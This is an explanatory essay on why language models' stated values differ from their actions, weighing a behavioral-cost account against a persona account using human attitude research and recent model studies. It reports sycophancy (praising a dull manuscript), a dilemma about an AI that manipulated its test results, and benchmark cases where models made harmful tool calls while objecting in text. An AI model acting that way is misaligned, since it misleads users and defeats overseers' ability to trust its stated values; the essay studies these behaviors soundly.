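# Trade-offs or shifting personas: explaining gaps between what language models say they value and what they do

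## What is the gap, and what are the two explanations of it?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model will readily answer questions about its own values, but researchers have found that models often act differently from what their answers suggest. The say-do gap is this difference between the values a model states and the way it acts. The gap matters because asking a model about its values is the easiest way to check them, and that check is of little use if the answers do not predict how the model acts.

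Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether honesty or pleasing the people it talks to matters more to it, and it picks honesty. Later, another user pastes in a short story, says it took two years to write, and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The story is dull, but the chatbot replies that it is wonderful and should go out at once. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

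### One attitude at two prices

The cost explanation holds that the chatbot had the same attitude toward honesty in both conversations. An attitude is a lasting tendency to favor or disfavor something, and it shows in both words and acts. Endorsing honesty in general is easy because it disappoints nobody, but being honest about the story means disappointing a hopeful writer. That is a behavioral cost, meaning anything that makes one act harder to perform than another act expressing the same attitude. Psychologists describe this in people with a formula called the Rasch model, in which the chance of an act depends on the attitude's strength minus the act's behavioral cost. On this explanation, the chatbot's attitude was strong enough for it to endorse honesty in general but too weak for it to be honest about the story.

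Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined a trade-off of this kind in detail in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Their example is telling a friend that a cake is a disaster. They used a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker scores every possible remark for how much truth it conveys, how good it will make the listener feel, and what it shows about the speaker's own priorities. The speaker weights the three scores, adds them up and tends to choose the remark with the highest total. The researchers gave language models short scenes with the speaker's true opinion (one to five stars) and eight possible remarks, then inferred the weights from the models' choices.

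When the models were instructed to be informative, or to be kind, the weights on those goals moved in the expected direction, and further than they do when people receive the same instructions. A trade-off can describe a polite untruth quite precisely, but it is less clear that the weights belong to a lasting persona. If a one-line instruction can change them that much, perhaps it has changed which persona is responding.

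### Two characters

That suspicion is the starting point of the persona explanation, and it comes from how developers build chatbots. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Much of that text records people talking, and predicting what someone will say next requires some understanding of that person, so the model learns to simulate many characters. Each of these characters, with its own traits and preferences, is a persona. In post-training, developers train the model further on conversations until it answers by default as one helpful character, the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this account. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona and not to the model.

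On this view, the general question about honesty led the model to play a thoughtful, principled character, and the hopeful writer led it to play an encouraging friend. Each behaved in character, so neither held a value and then failed to act on it.

Personas can affect flattery. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models with 275 character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and measured how far each model agreed with users who stated an opinion and sought agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But in those same nine models, the average character flattered users less than the model did with no character assigned, which complicates the persona explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy by default and 0.05 on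 average across the characters. The ordinary Assistant therefore already flatters users without a friendlier persona replacing it. The experiment also assigned characters by explicit instruction, whereas nobody told the chatbot with the short story to play one.

In both explanations, the chatbot's trained parameters, the numbers that pretraining and post-training set, were identical in the two conversations. Only the context differed, meaning the text a model processes when it replies, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. The trade-off explanation is that being honest in the new context required giving up more of the chatbot's other aims, whereas the persona explanation is that the new context changed which persona was replying.

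### Putting preferences on a scale

Testing either idea requires measuring what a model prefers. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked, and a revealed preference is what its choices show it prefers. The distinction comes from economics, where what people say they prefer often differs from what they buy.

A common method turns many small choices into a utility ranking, a scale of how much a model prefers each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, in both orders, and required it to answer A or B. The simplest formula for turning such answers into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score u:

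P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To fit the ranking, researchers find the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Mazeika and colleagues used a closely related formula, in which each option's score varies randomly around an average. If the fitted scores predict the choices well, the preferences are coherent. In the largest models they tested, preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) occurred less than 1% of the time.

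Fitting a single ranking to a model's choices assumes that the model has one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenged that assumption using seven models of modest size. In one task, a model chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not account for the number and size of such cycles. A mixture of several rankings, with different ones applying on different occasions, often predicted the choices better.

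Those several rankings need not be several personas, because the pattern also appeared when models judged which of two cities has more people, a question that doesn't involve values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers to that question took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas took only one. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the models.

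### What counts as behavior

Studies of the say-do gap compare statements with "behavior", and they use that word for quite different things.

Some of them record choices between abstract values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking, for instance, which of two values is more important to uphold. They treated the answers as stated preferences, which seems right, since picking the word "honesty" from a pair is hardly different from praising honesty.

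Other studies record choices in hypothetical scenarios. Chiu and colleagues compared models' answers to abstract questions about values with their choices in 3,000 invented dilemmas. In one, an AI system has manipulated its test results, and exposing it would halt promising trials for dying patients. The researchers ranked 16 values by how often the models chose the action that supported each one. This ranking bore little relation to the one from the abstract questions. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Both models put privacy 14th when asked about it and first in the dilemmas. The researchers call the dilemma choices "revealed" preferences.

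Researchers disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then described a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians and asked whether it should swerve. They counted the second answer as a revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the car scenario was "not an actual choice that the model plausibly inferred it was facing". In their own experiments, 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose.

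The objection is a good one, because a model's choice in a story about a car is still a statement rather than an action. Rankings built from hypothetical choices can predict more such choices well and still have little bearing on anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted 28 of these rankings, and each predicted new choices with better than 85% accuracy. But promising a model that good work would bring about an outcome it ranked highly had no reliable effect on its work.

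That leaves the acts a model carries out. Separating these from statements takes some care with a chatbot, because everything it does is text. Praising the dull story is still an act, since the writer asked for a verdict and may now send the manuscript off because of it. The clearest cases involve models that can operate other software, where a refusal and a command to delete a file have different results.

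### Evidence for the gap

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters. They asked a model each question in ten paraphrases and took the share of answers favoring a principle as its stated preference. Then they wrote concrete cases that pitted the same principles against each other, changing one detail at a time and keeping the prompts separate so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Their main measure is the difference between the stated share and the share in the concrete cases, where zero means no change and one means a complete reversal. It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models differed more on KL divergence (0.697 and 0.424), a second measure that rises steeply when a concrete case makes a formerly rare answer common. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because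 it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions and so gave them no stated preference to compare.

An average shift of more than a third is large, but the worked examples suggest that it combines several things. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life for five and had the car swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but it refused when the swerve would hit two. Acting on the principle now meant hitting more people, which fits the trade-off explanation. In another example, the model said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When told "You are Peter", it chose the better-looking, lower-paid woman, but when told "You are Kate", it chose the plainer, higher-paid man. That prompt assigns the model a persona. The general question was also about what people do, not about the model's values. A single score covers both cases, so the size of the average is not evidence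 for one explanation over the other.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used a test closer to a chatbot's daily work. The test, VALDI, contains 4,941 scenarios in which somebody wants advice. For each scenario, a model first rated each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, achievement and tradition, as something the advice should encourage, discourage or leave alone. The model then wrote the advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning, and other models judged which values the advice promoted.

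Reasoning before answering does not reliably bring a model's advice closer to its ratings. Rakshit and colleagues scored the match between the two on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered directly and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, rising from 0.477 to 0.498. Models often mentioned a value in their reasoning but left it out of their final advice, particularly achievement, power and stimulation.

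The low scores overstate the conflict somewhat. The scoring treats a value that the advice never touches as neutral, so a model that endorses benevolence loses points for sensible advice that doesn't mention it, even though the two don't conflict. Rakshit and colleagues also report an average distance of 0.1685 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means the opposite stance on every value. That is equivalent to about three values in ten being one step off, for instance rated "encourage" but absent from the advice. The judging models' agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect, and their errors probably lower the scores too. A gap remains, but a good part of it may be omission. The models also wrote actual advice, but for imaginary people, so VALDI tests something between a hypothetical choice and an act carried out.

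Other work also finds a gap. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but scored 65.6% on a measure of altruistic behavior. *Lumen-bench* (2026) has the starkest cases, from models with access to software tools. In 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it made a harmful call while refusing or objecting in its text. The rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Three other models, including GPT-5.4, made no substantive tool calls, so they have no rate.

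### What each explanation commits its holder to

The trade-off explanation of the flattered writer requires that the model had the same attitude toward honesty in both conversations, and that this attitude would show up elsewhere in what it says and does. Honesty must also have had a downside in the conversation about the story that it didn't have in answering the general question, and that downside should be identifiable without pointing to the gap itself. Otherwise every failure to act on a stated value would count as proof of a hidden downside, and the explanation could never be shown to be wrong.

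The persona explanation requires that the model change personas between being asked about its values and acting, and it needs evidence of that change other than the behavior it is meant to explain. It doesn't require that acting on a stated value means giving up something else. A model may flatter as easily in the persona of an encouraging friend as it speaks candidly in the persona of a principled character.

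One can believe in both trade-offs and personas. A single persona that lasts through both conversations could weigh honesty against a writer's feelings, and the trade-off explanation would then be true of that persona. But if the persona that praised the story never cared much about honesty, it made no such trade-off.

Both explanations have trouble with the *Lumen-bench* cases. The model objects and makes the harmful call together, which leaves very little opportunity for a shift between personas. But the trade-off explanation needs a reason why withholding the call would involve a greater sacrifice than objecting in words, since withholding it takes no work.

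## How does behavioral cost explain the gap in people?

Psychologists were arguing about the gap between what people say and what they do long before language models existed. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and hotels and restaurants almost always served them. He later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere had shown that a questionnaire can be a poor guide to how people tend to act. They think the many readers who concluded that attitudes don't guide behavior misread the case.

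Later evidence strengthened the doubt. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the available studies and found that attitudes rarely accounted for even 10% of the variation in behavior. Norbert Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, puts more recent estimates of the correlation at around 0.40, once researchers allow for the conditions that strengthen or weaken it. A correlation of that size still accounts for only 16% of the variation.

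### Easy acts and hard acts

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that people seem inconsistent because researchers ignore how hard each act is. At LaPiere's hotels, for example, a manager could easily write "no" to a stranger, but turning away a polite couple at the front desk meant a scene in front of other guests. A manager with a mild prejudice might well refuse by letter and give in at the desk, and a single attitude would explain both. It would be harder to explain a manager who turned the couple away in person but wrote back that they were welcome.

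The same thing can happen when people only answer questions. *Attitudes vs. Actions Versus Attitudes vs. Attitudes* reports a 1969 survey of 640 white residents of Detroit. In principle, 13% accepted job discrimination, but 41% accepted it if the harmony of the firm required it, and 52% if most of the white workers favored it. It was evidently harder to oppose discrimination in some of these questions than in others.

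Campbell wanted to use such differences in difficulty to measure attitudes. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare his idea to a math test. A student who can add but can't integrate isn't being inconsistent, because integration is harder. The hardest problems a student can solve show the student's ability. Likewise, the hardest things people will do for a cause show how much they favor it. This difficulty, or behavioral cost, can come from the effort, time or money an action takes, or from the discomfort of breaking a social norm.

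For the measurement, Campbell proposed a model that Louis Guttman had published in 1944. The model ranks acts by difficulty and assumes that anyone who performs one act also performs all the easier ones. For example, four things an environmentalist might do, from easiest to hardest, are agreeing that humans cause climate change, voting for a green candidate, regularly recycling cardboard, and giving up meat. The model rules out someone who gives up meat but doesn't recycle. Of the 16 possible combinations of these acts, it permits only five: none, the easiest one, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four.

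Such vegetarians exist. People forget things, misread questions and have odd habits, and a model that allows no exceptions will fail on almost any real data. This was one reason Campbell's idea went unused for decades. In 2010, Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig revived it as the Campbell paradigm, the theory that behavior depends on the strength of an attitude and the behavioral cost of the act. They counted words as acts with a low behavioral cost, and they replaced Guttman's model with one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had devised for ability tests, which predicts only how likely each act is.

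### The formula at work

The Rasch model gives the probability that a person performs an act as

P(act) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where θ (theta) is the strength of the person's attitude and δ (delta) is the cost of the act. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the attitude and the cost in place of the two options' scores. Attitude and cost share one scale, and its zero point is arbitrary, so a negative cost doesn't mean that the act is a pleasure. It only means that the act is easier than one with a cost of zero.

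Suppose a person's attitude toward protecting the environment (θ) is 1. The behavioral cost (δ) is −2 for saying that protecting the environment matters and 2 for cycling to work instead of driving. The formula gives a probability of 0.95 for the statement, where θ − δ is 3, and 0.27 for cycling, where θ − δ is −1. With the same attitude, this person will almost certainly say that protecting the environment matters but will probably drive to work.

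| Attitude (θ) | Chance of saying it (δ = −2) | Chance of doing it (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

People with stronger attitudes are more likely to do both. But on a questionnaire, the second and third people in the table look nearly identical, because both almost always say yes. The question is too easy to separate them, just as a simple addition problem can't separate a good mathematician from an average one. A survey of such questions will predict cycling badly even if attitudes matter a great deal.

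The Rasch model also turns Guttman's prohibition into a prediction. If only the attitude links the two acts, the person with an attitude of 1 has a 70% chance of saying it without doing it, and just over a 1% chance of doing it without saying it. The first outcome is about 55 times as likely as the second for all three people in the table, because the ratio depends only on the difference between the two costs (e to the power of 4 is about 55). If a survey found many people who cycle to work for the environment's sake but won't say that the environment matters, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

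*Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (Kaiser, Arnold and Otto, 2014) applies this reasoning to organ donation. In countries where people have to sign up as donors, about 10% do. Where people are donors unless they opt out, about 90% remain donors. Kaiser and his coauthors argue that attitudes matter as well as the default, because signing up and failing to opt out are different acts, and most people favor donation enough for the second but not for the first. In the formula, going from 10% to 90% requires the behavioral cost to fall by about 4.4 points, slightly more than the difference between talking and cycling in the example above. This assumes that people in the two groups of countries have similar attitudes toward donation, which a comparison of countries can't establish.

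The costs that the three researchers list go beyond filling out and mailing a form, which seems like too little effort to explain a difference that large. They also include the mental effort of deciding, a reluctance to give up what one already has, and the risk of disapproval for departing from what the default implies is normal.

### What the data have to look like

The two-term formula requires, first, that words and acts lie on one dimension, so that people who endorse a cause more strongly also do more for it. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, tested this by giving a questionnaire to 787 residents of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. It contained 50 items about what people had done for the environment and 48 statements of opinion, intention and the like about the same behaviors. After a correction for measurement error, scores on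 the two sets correlated at 0.83. The researchers also divided all 98 items into two mixed sets with no item in common, and those correlated at 0.94.

These correlations are high, but the "acts" were people's own accounts of what they had done, so the study compared one set of self-reports with another. *The dominance of introspective measures and what this implies* warns that relying so heavily on self-reports can by itself produce agreement between measures. For example, someone who likes to look green can exaggerate in both halves of a questionnaire.

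The order of behavioral costs must also be the same for everyone measured. If cycling is harder than recycling for some people and easier for others, neither act has a single cost, and researchers can't infer the strength of a person's attitude from which acts they do. For environmental attitudes, Kaiser and his coauthors report that the theory holds for about 95% of people in a given society, but they don't expect the same order in every society. They give the example of switching off the engine at a red light, which 41% of drivers did in Zürich, 12–15% in two German cities, and 2% in Eindhoven in the Netherlands. Dutch traffic lights at the time gave no yellow warning before turning green, so drivers who switched off the engine risked holding up traffic. Researchers therefore have to check the order for each population, and they can't assume that an order found in people would hold for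 language models.

The last requirement is that attitude and cost offset each other additively. One more point of attitude makes up for one more point of cost, no matter how strong the attitude was to start with. Under the Campbell paradigm, making an act easier therefore raises the odds of it by the same factor for enthusiasts and skeptics. The theory of planned behavior, probably the best-known rival, instead holds that people's intentions predict their behavior better when they feel in control of the situation. Someone who sees no way of reaching the bus stop won't take the bus, however keen on public transport they become. Researchers who study defaults often assume that a default sways only people with weak preferences.

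Pooled data from 3,338 people support the simpler view. Kaiser and his coauthors report that environmental attitude correlated with behavior at 0.54, regardless of how difficult the behavior was. The analysis left out acts that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of people performed. That is reasonable, since an attitude can't make much visible difference to something that everybody does, but it would exclude many statements of values, because nearly everybody makes them.

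### Trains, engines and Ronald Reagan

Taube, Kibbe and colleagues tested additivity directly in *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Sustainable Travel Behavior*, running three studies with 529, 382 and 176 participants. They used self-reports, an online scenario and observed behavior. In the first study, they asked drivers how often they turned off the engine at red lights and railroad crossings, and compared cars with and without an automatic stop/start system. In the second, they examined how distance, season and owning a car affect the way people choose to travel. In the third, a navigation system suggested the greener route to some participants.

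Both attitude and circumstances affected what people did, and the two effects added together. If circumstances had mattered more or less for people with weak attitudes than for people with strong ones, the analysis would have shown an interaction. The interaction was never significantly different from zero, and it averaged 0.04 across the three studies (as a partial correlation, where 0.10 is the usual mark of a small effect). Because a small study can easily miss an interaction, Taube and colleagues also ran a second test, which showed that the interaction was reliably smaller than a small effect.

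This is the most useful evidence for the theory, because the researchers could say beforehand which circumstances should make an act easier. However, drivers choose their own cars, so the stop/start comparison isn't a clean experiment. Results in the wider literature are also more mixed. Taube and colleagues mention one study of travel choices in which intentions did interact with access to a car, and another in which students' intentions predicted their use of public transport better when they felt more in control.

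The other main example is Kaiser and Wilson's reanalysis of data from the 1984 US presidential election. 2,257 people had responded to 44 statements, 22 about Ronald Reagan and 22 about Walter Mondale. Some statements were judgments, such as whether the candidate set a good example, and others were about feelings, such as pride. Kaiser and Wilson used the Rasch model to turn each person's answers into one score running from pro-Mondale to pro-Reagan, and the model fit the data acceptably.

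That score alone accounted for 77% of the variation in how people intended to vote and 72% in how they later said they had voted. Both figures use a version of explained variance adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable with Wicker's 10%. Predictions based on the attitude score were right for 87% of the voters, compared with 58% for guessing "Reagan" every time.

So a general attitude can predict a specific act very well. But the study provides little evidence about behavioral cost, because voting for Reagan took no more effort than voting for Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that the statements covered too narrow a range of costs and that they had no theory of which should be hardest to endorse. They also found that two attitudes, one toward each candidate, fitted the 44 answers significantly better than one. The two correlated at only −0.44, so liking Reagan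 was partly separate from disliking Mondale. Using both raised the explained variation in reported votes only from 72.0% to 74.5%, so one dimension was good enough for predicting votes, though not for describing what voters thought.

*Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude* (Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke, 2021) tests more directly whether it takes an attitude to offset behavioral costs. In its two field studies, of 396 and 252 people, those who performed costlier acts professed stronger attitudes. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if doing something costly for a cause led people to value it more.

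### Is the argument circular?

If the only evidence that Anna cares about the environment is that she cycles to work, then saying that she cycles because she cares explains nothing. Campbell worried that his proposal was circular in this way. In reply, Kaiser and Wilson use one set of behaviors, the indicators, to estimate the attitude, and then use the attitude to explain a different set, the consequences. In the election study, the indicators were people's judgments and feelings about the candidates, and the votes they reported after the election were a consequence that the indicators could have failed to predict.

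This answers the objection for attitudes. Costs are a harder case because the Campbell paradigm usually infers the cost of an act from how many people perform it. Giving up meat counts as costly because few people do it, so its cost can't also explain why few people do it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by making predictions in advance. Kaiser and Wilson say that researchers should work out on conceptual grounds which acts ought to be harder, then check whether the Rasch model puts them in that order. Researchers can also change something that should make an act easier, as a stop/start system does, and see whether everyone performs it more often. The organ donation example does neither precisely, since almost any difference between the two systems could count as a cost after the fact.

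Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010) described the link between an attitude and the acts that express it as formal and not causal. On their account, having a strong attitude toward protecting the environment just means being likely to do the things that protect it. Such a link can show that a say-do gap is no contradiction, but it doesn't identify what produced the gap. Kaiser and Wilson (2025), in *Explaining behavior with mental attributes*, do discuss attitudes as possible causes, and argue that researchers must first show that their attitude measures are valid.

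People may also act for reasons unrelated to the attitude. Anna may cycle because it is cheap, while a committed environmentalist drives because of a bad knee. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, argue that low correlations between attitudes and behavior therefore don't show that attitudes are unimportant, because a reason can matter a good deal to the people who have it and still explain little of the variation across everyone. The point is fair, but it also means that any single act is a poor indicator of an attitude. The other reasons start to cancel out only across a range of acts that serve the same goal.

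### Attitudes made on the spot

The explanations so far assume that people have lasting attitudes to weigh against a cost. Schwarz thinks psychology can do without lasting attitudes. In his account, people form an evaluation when they need one, from whatever comes to mind then. He thinks this makes sense because acting well requires knowing whether something is good or bad for you in the current situation, and a fixed evaluation from the past would often be misleading. *Attitude Research* describes attitudes as constructs that researchers invented, and attributes their popularity to a common preference for explaining behavior by people's dispositions.

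Part of the case comes from tests whose results vary with context, although some psychologists had hoped they would reveal lasting attitudes independent of it. The tests measure how quickly people respond to words or pictures, which leaves them little time to adjust their answers. In one experiment that Schwarz cites, the same Black faces drew more negative automatic responses when shown in front of an urban street than in front of a church. People also respond automatically to things they have never seen before, for which they can't have stored an attitude.

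Critics object that people's answers are often quite stable. Schwarz replies that people will reach similar judgments whenever similar information comes to mind, either because the situation is the same or because they always think of the same things. On this view, the say-do gap arises because people think of different things when they answer a question and when they act. Someone who answers a survey question about the environment may think of melting glaciers, but on a wet Monday morning the same person thinks of the rain and a meeting at nine. The Campbell paradigm treats the rain as a cost that leaves the person's attitude unchanged, whereas Schwarz treats it as part of the evaluation itself and holds that there is no separate underlying attitude.

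What people say should therefore predict what they do best when they have the same thing in mind while speaking and while acting. In an experiment Schwarz cites, people's opinions of former substance abusers as a group better predicted their behavior toward a particular one when the description of that individual matched their idea of the group.

He also emphasizes a finding that people with strong attitudes resist deliberate persuasion but are swayed as much as anyone else by the order or wording of survey questions. Schwarz's explanation is that people are wary of an argument from someone else but trust a thought prompted by a question, because they take it for their own. The finding is hard to reconcile with the traditional view of attitudes. It fits better with the Campbell paradigm, in which a question that makes "yes" easier to say should raise the odds of a "yes" equally for everybody.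 However, the two literatures define a strong attitude somewhat differently. Survey researchers often measure how important an issue is to a person, whereas θ measures how much the person favors something.

The best reply to Schwarz comes from the Saxony-Anhalt questionnaire. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel compare their two sets of items to a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer. The sets share no items, yet people's scores on them correlated at 0.94. That would be surprising if each answer depended only on the thoughts that question prompted, so it is reasonable to think both sets measure something real. But everyone answered both sets in one questionnaire, and Schwarz expects consistency when the situation stays the same. The election data are better in this respect, because people rated the candidates before the election and reported their votes after it. Even so, voters in a presidential campaign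 hear the same things about the candidates week after week, and would probably have the same things in mind both times.

Schwarz doubts that any critical experiment could settle whether people have attitudes or construct them. He thinks the choice depends on which theory is simpler and leads to more discoveries, and he opens his article with Ockham's advice against unnecessary assumptions. Kaiser and Wilson also claim simplicity, since their formula needs only one number for each person and one for each act. Schwarz assumes less about what people keep in their minds, but he has to know what comes to mind in each situation before he can predict what anyone will do. That is often much harder to find out than a behavioral cost such as the price of a bus ticket.

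## What could count as a cost to a language model?

If the cost explanation is right, acting on a value costs a language model more than stating it. The cost can't be a bus fare or a wet walk to work, as it might be for a person. The candidates are longer output, points forfeited in a game, setbacks to other aims that training instilled, and consequences that the prompt describes. For each of them, it matters what the model would lose and whether anything inside it registers the loss.

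### Effort

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word, and each token requires another pass through the model's parameters. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Hard problems tend to take more tokens, so the number of tokens looks like the natural counterpart of human effort.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave six kinds of reasoning problem to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and compared the length of the models' reasoning with the time people had needed. Within every task, the models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Changing the models' three-level effort setting hardly affected the average length of their reasoning on arithmetic, and affected it only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works more as an upper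 limit than as a dial, and that training had already determined how much reasoning each problem gets.

They also report that the match with human times was equally good at all three levels. This is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because the setting barely changed the length. Their statistical test, on 12 combinations of model and task, was inconclusive.

Newer models respond to the effort setting far more. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier than an upper limit. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, even though more effort could not raise the success rate. Turning reasoning off did not reliably reduce the cost. With reasoning off, one version of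 GPT-5.6 made an average of 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much.

A person who disliked exertion would stop once the job was done, but language models often carry on, and the user, not the model, pays for the tokens. Developers can train a model to be brief. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which the reward for a correct answer shrank the longer the model took to reach it. On a set of math problems, responses became 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for another, with about the same accuracy. But the penalty applied only during training, so the trained model tends to be brief but loses nothing when it writes a longer response.

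Some evidence suggests that a model can register a shrinking budget. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, identified internal activation patterns for 171 emotion concepts. The pattern for "desperate" became active when Claude recognized that it had used much of its computing allowance, and Claude then reasoned that it had to be efficient. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models may develop such patterns because training pushes them to act like a humanlike character. If so, the desperation may belong to that persona.

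Effort is a poor explanation for most gaps between what models say they value and what they do. Telling a hopeful writer that their story is dull takes about as many words as telling them it is wonderful, and refusing a harmful request usually takes fewer words than carrying it out.

### Points

A person who gives away half of ten dollars loses five dollars, but a model that gives away half of ten points only changes a number in a text. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models divide money in allocation games. Most favored equal splits, and the models' estimated aversion to inequality was higher than is typical of people. The models may be unusually fair, but they would also share freely if the payoffs meant nothing to them. They kept more for themselves when the social context of the game was hidden.

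A model may also forfeit something by mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They jointly estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and how often it looked only one round ahead, repeated its last move or chose without regard to the payoffs. A model that drains a shared resource may give its own payoff a high weight, or it may not have considered the next round. Allowing for such errors improved predictions of the models' play, and the estimates from one game helped to predict play in the others. Preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently do so.

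The closest evidence so far that a language model registers a loss concerns correct answers. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem. Other neurons track sudden changes in the chance of success, and the activity of one of these dipped when the reasoning went wrong. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of the first group in a single layer, accuracy on a math test fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers they tried. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that the same neurons respond to lost points, let alone to a writer's disappointment. Experiments that offer models rewards or raise prices test more directly whether such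 losses matter.

### Rival aims

Post-training usually rewards a model for several things at once, such as being accurate and pleasing the user. When one reply can't do both, choosing accuracy means giving up some approval. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it fits the case of the flattered writer better than effort or points do.

The polite-speech study by Murthy and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure such a trade-off. The eight remarks a speaker can choose from are four descriptions of, say, a friend's cake and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The analysis has five steps:

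1. The researchers ask the language model what each remark literally means. For every star rating, it answers whether a speaker with that opinion thought the cake was "amazing", "not amazing" and so on.
2. From these answers they calculate what a listener would infer from each remark. The listener allows for politeness, and so infers both a star rating and how much the speaker cares about truth relative to kindness.
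3. These inferences determine each remark's scores for truth, kindness and self-presentation. The first rises with how well the listener can recover the true rating, the second with the number of stars the listener infers, and the third with how well the remark conveys the balance of truth and kindness that the speaker wants to project.
4. The probability of a remark is proportional to exp(α × U), where U is the weighted total of its scores. The larger α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the top-scoring remark.
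5. The researchers then work backwards from the language model's choices to the weights, α and the projected balance.

People who try to be both honest and kind tend to call a friend's one-star cake "not amazing", which conveys some of the truth and spares some of the friend's feelings.

The fitted values form sensible patterns. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all truth), models that reasoned before answering projected a balance about 0.2 closer to truth than versions that didn't. When instructed to make the listener feel good, models put a lot of weight on appearing kind but little on informing the listener or on the listener's feelings, which Murthy and colleagues regard as a signature of sycophancy. They also followed eight training runs with smaller models, where the weights moved most in the first quarter of training and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than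 the feedback data.

However, none of this proves that a language model weighs anything. On choices left out of the fitting, the formula's average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted values and 0.06 with random ones. This shows that the fitted values carry information, but the formula wasn't compared with one that has no trade-off. The three weights are also shares of a fixed total, so more weight on kindness always leaves less for the other two, and the formula will describe any set of choices as a trade-off.

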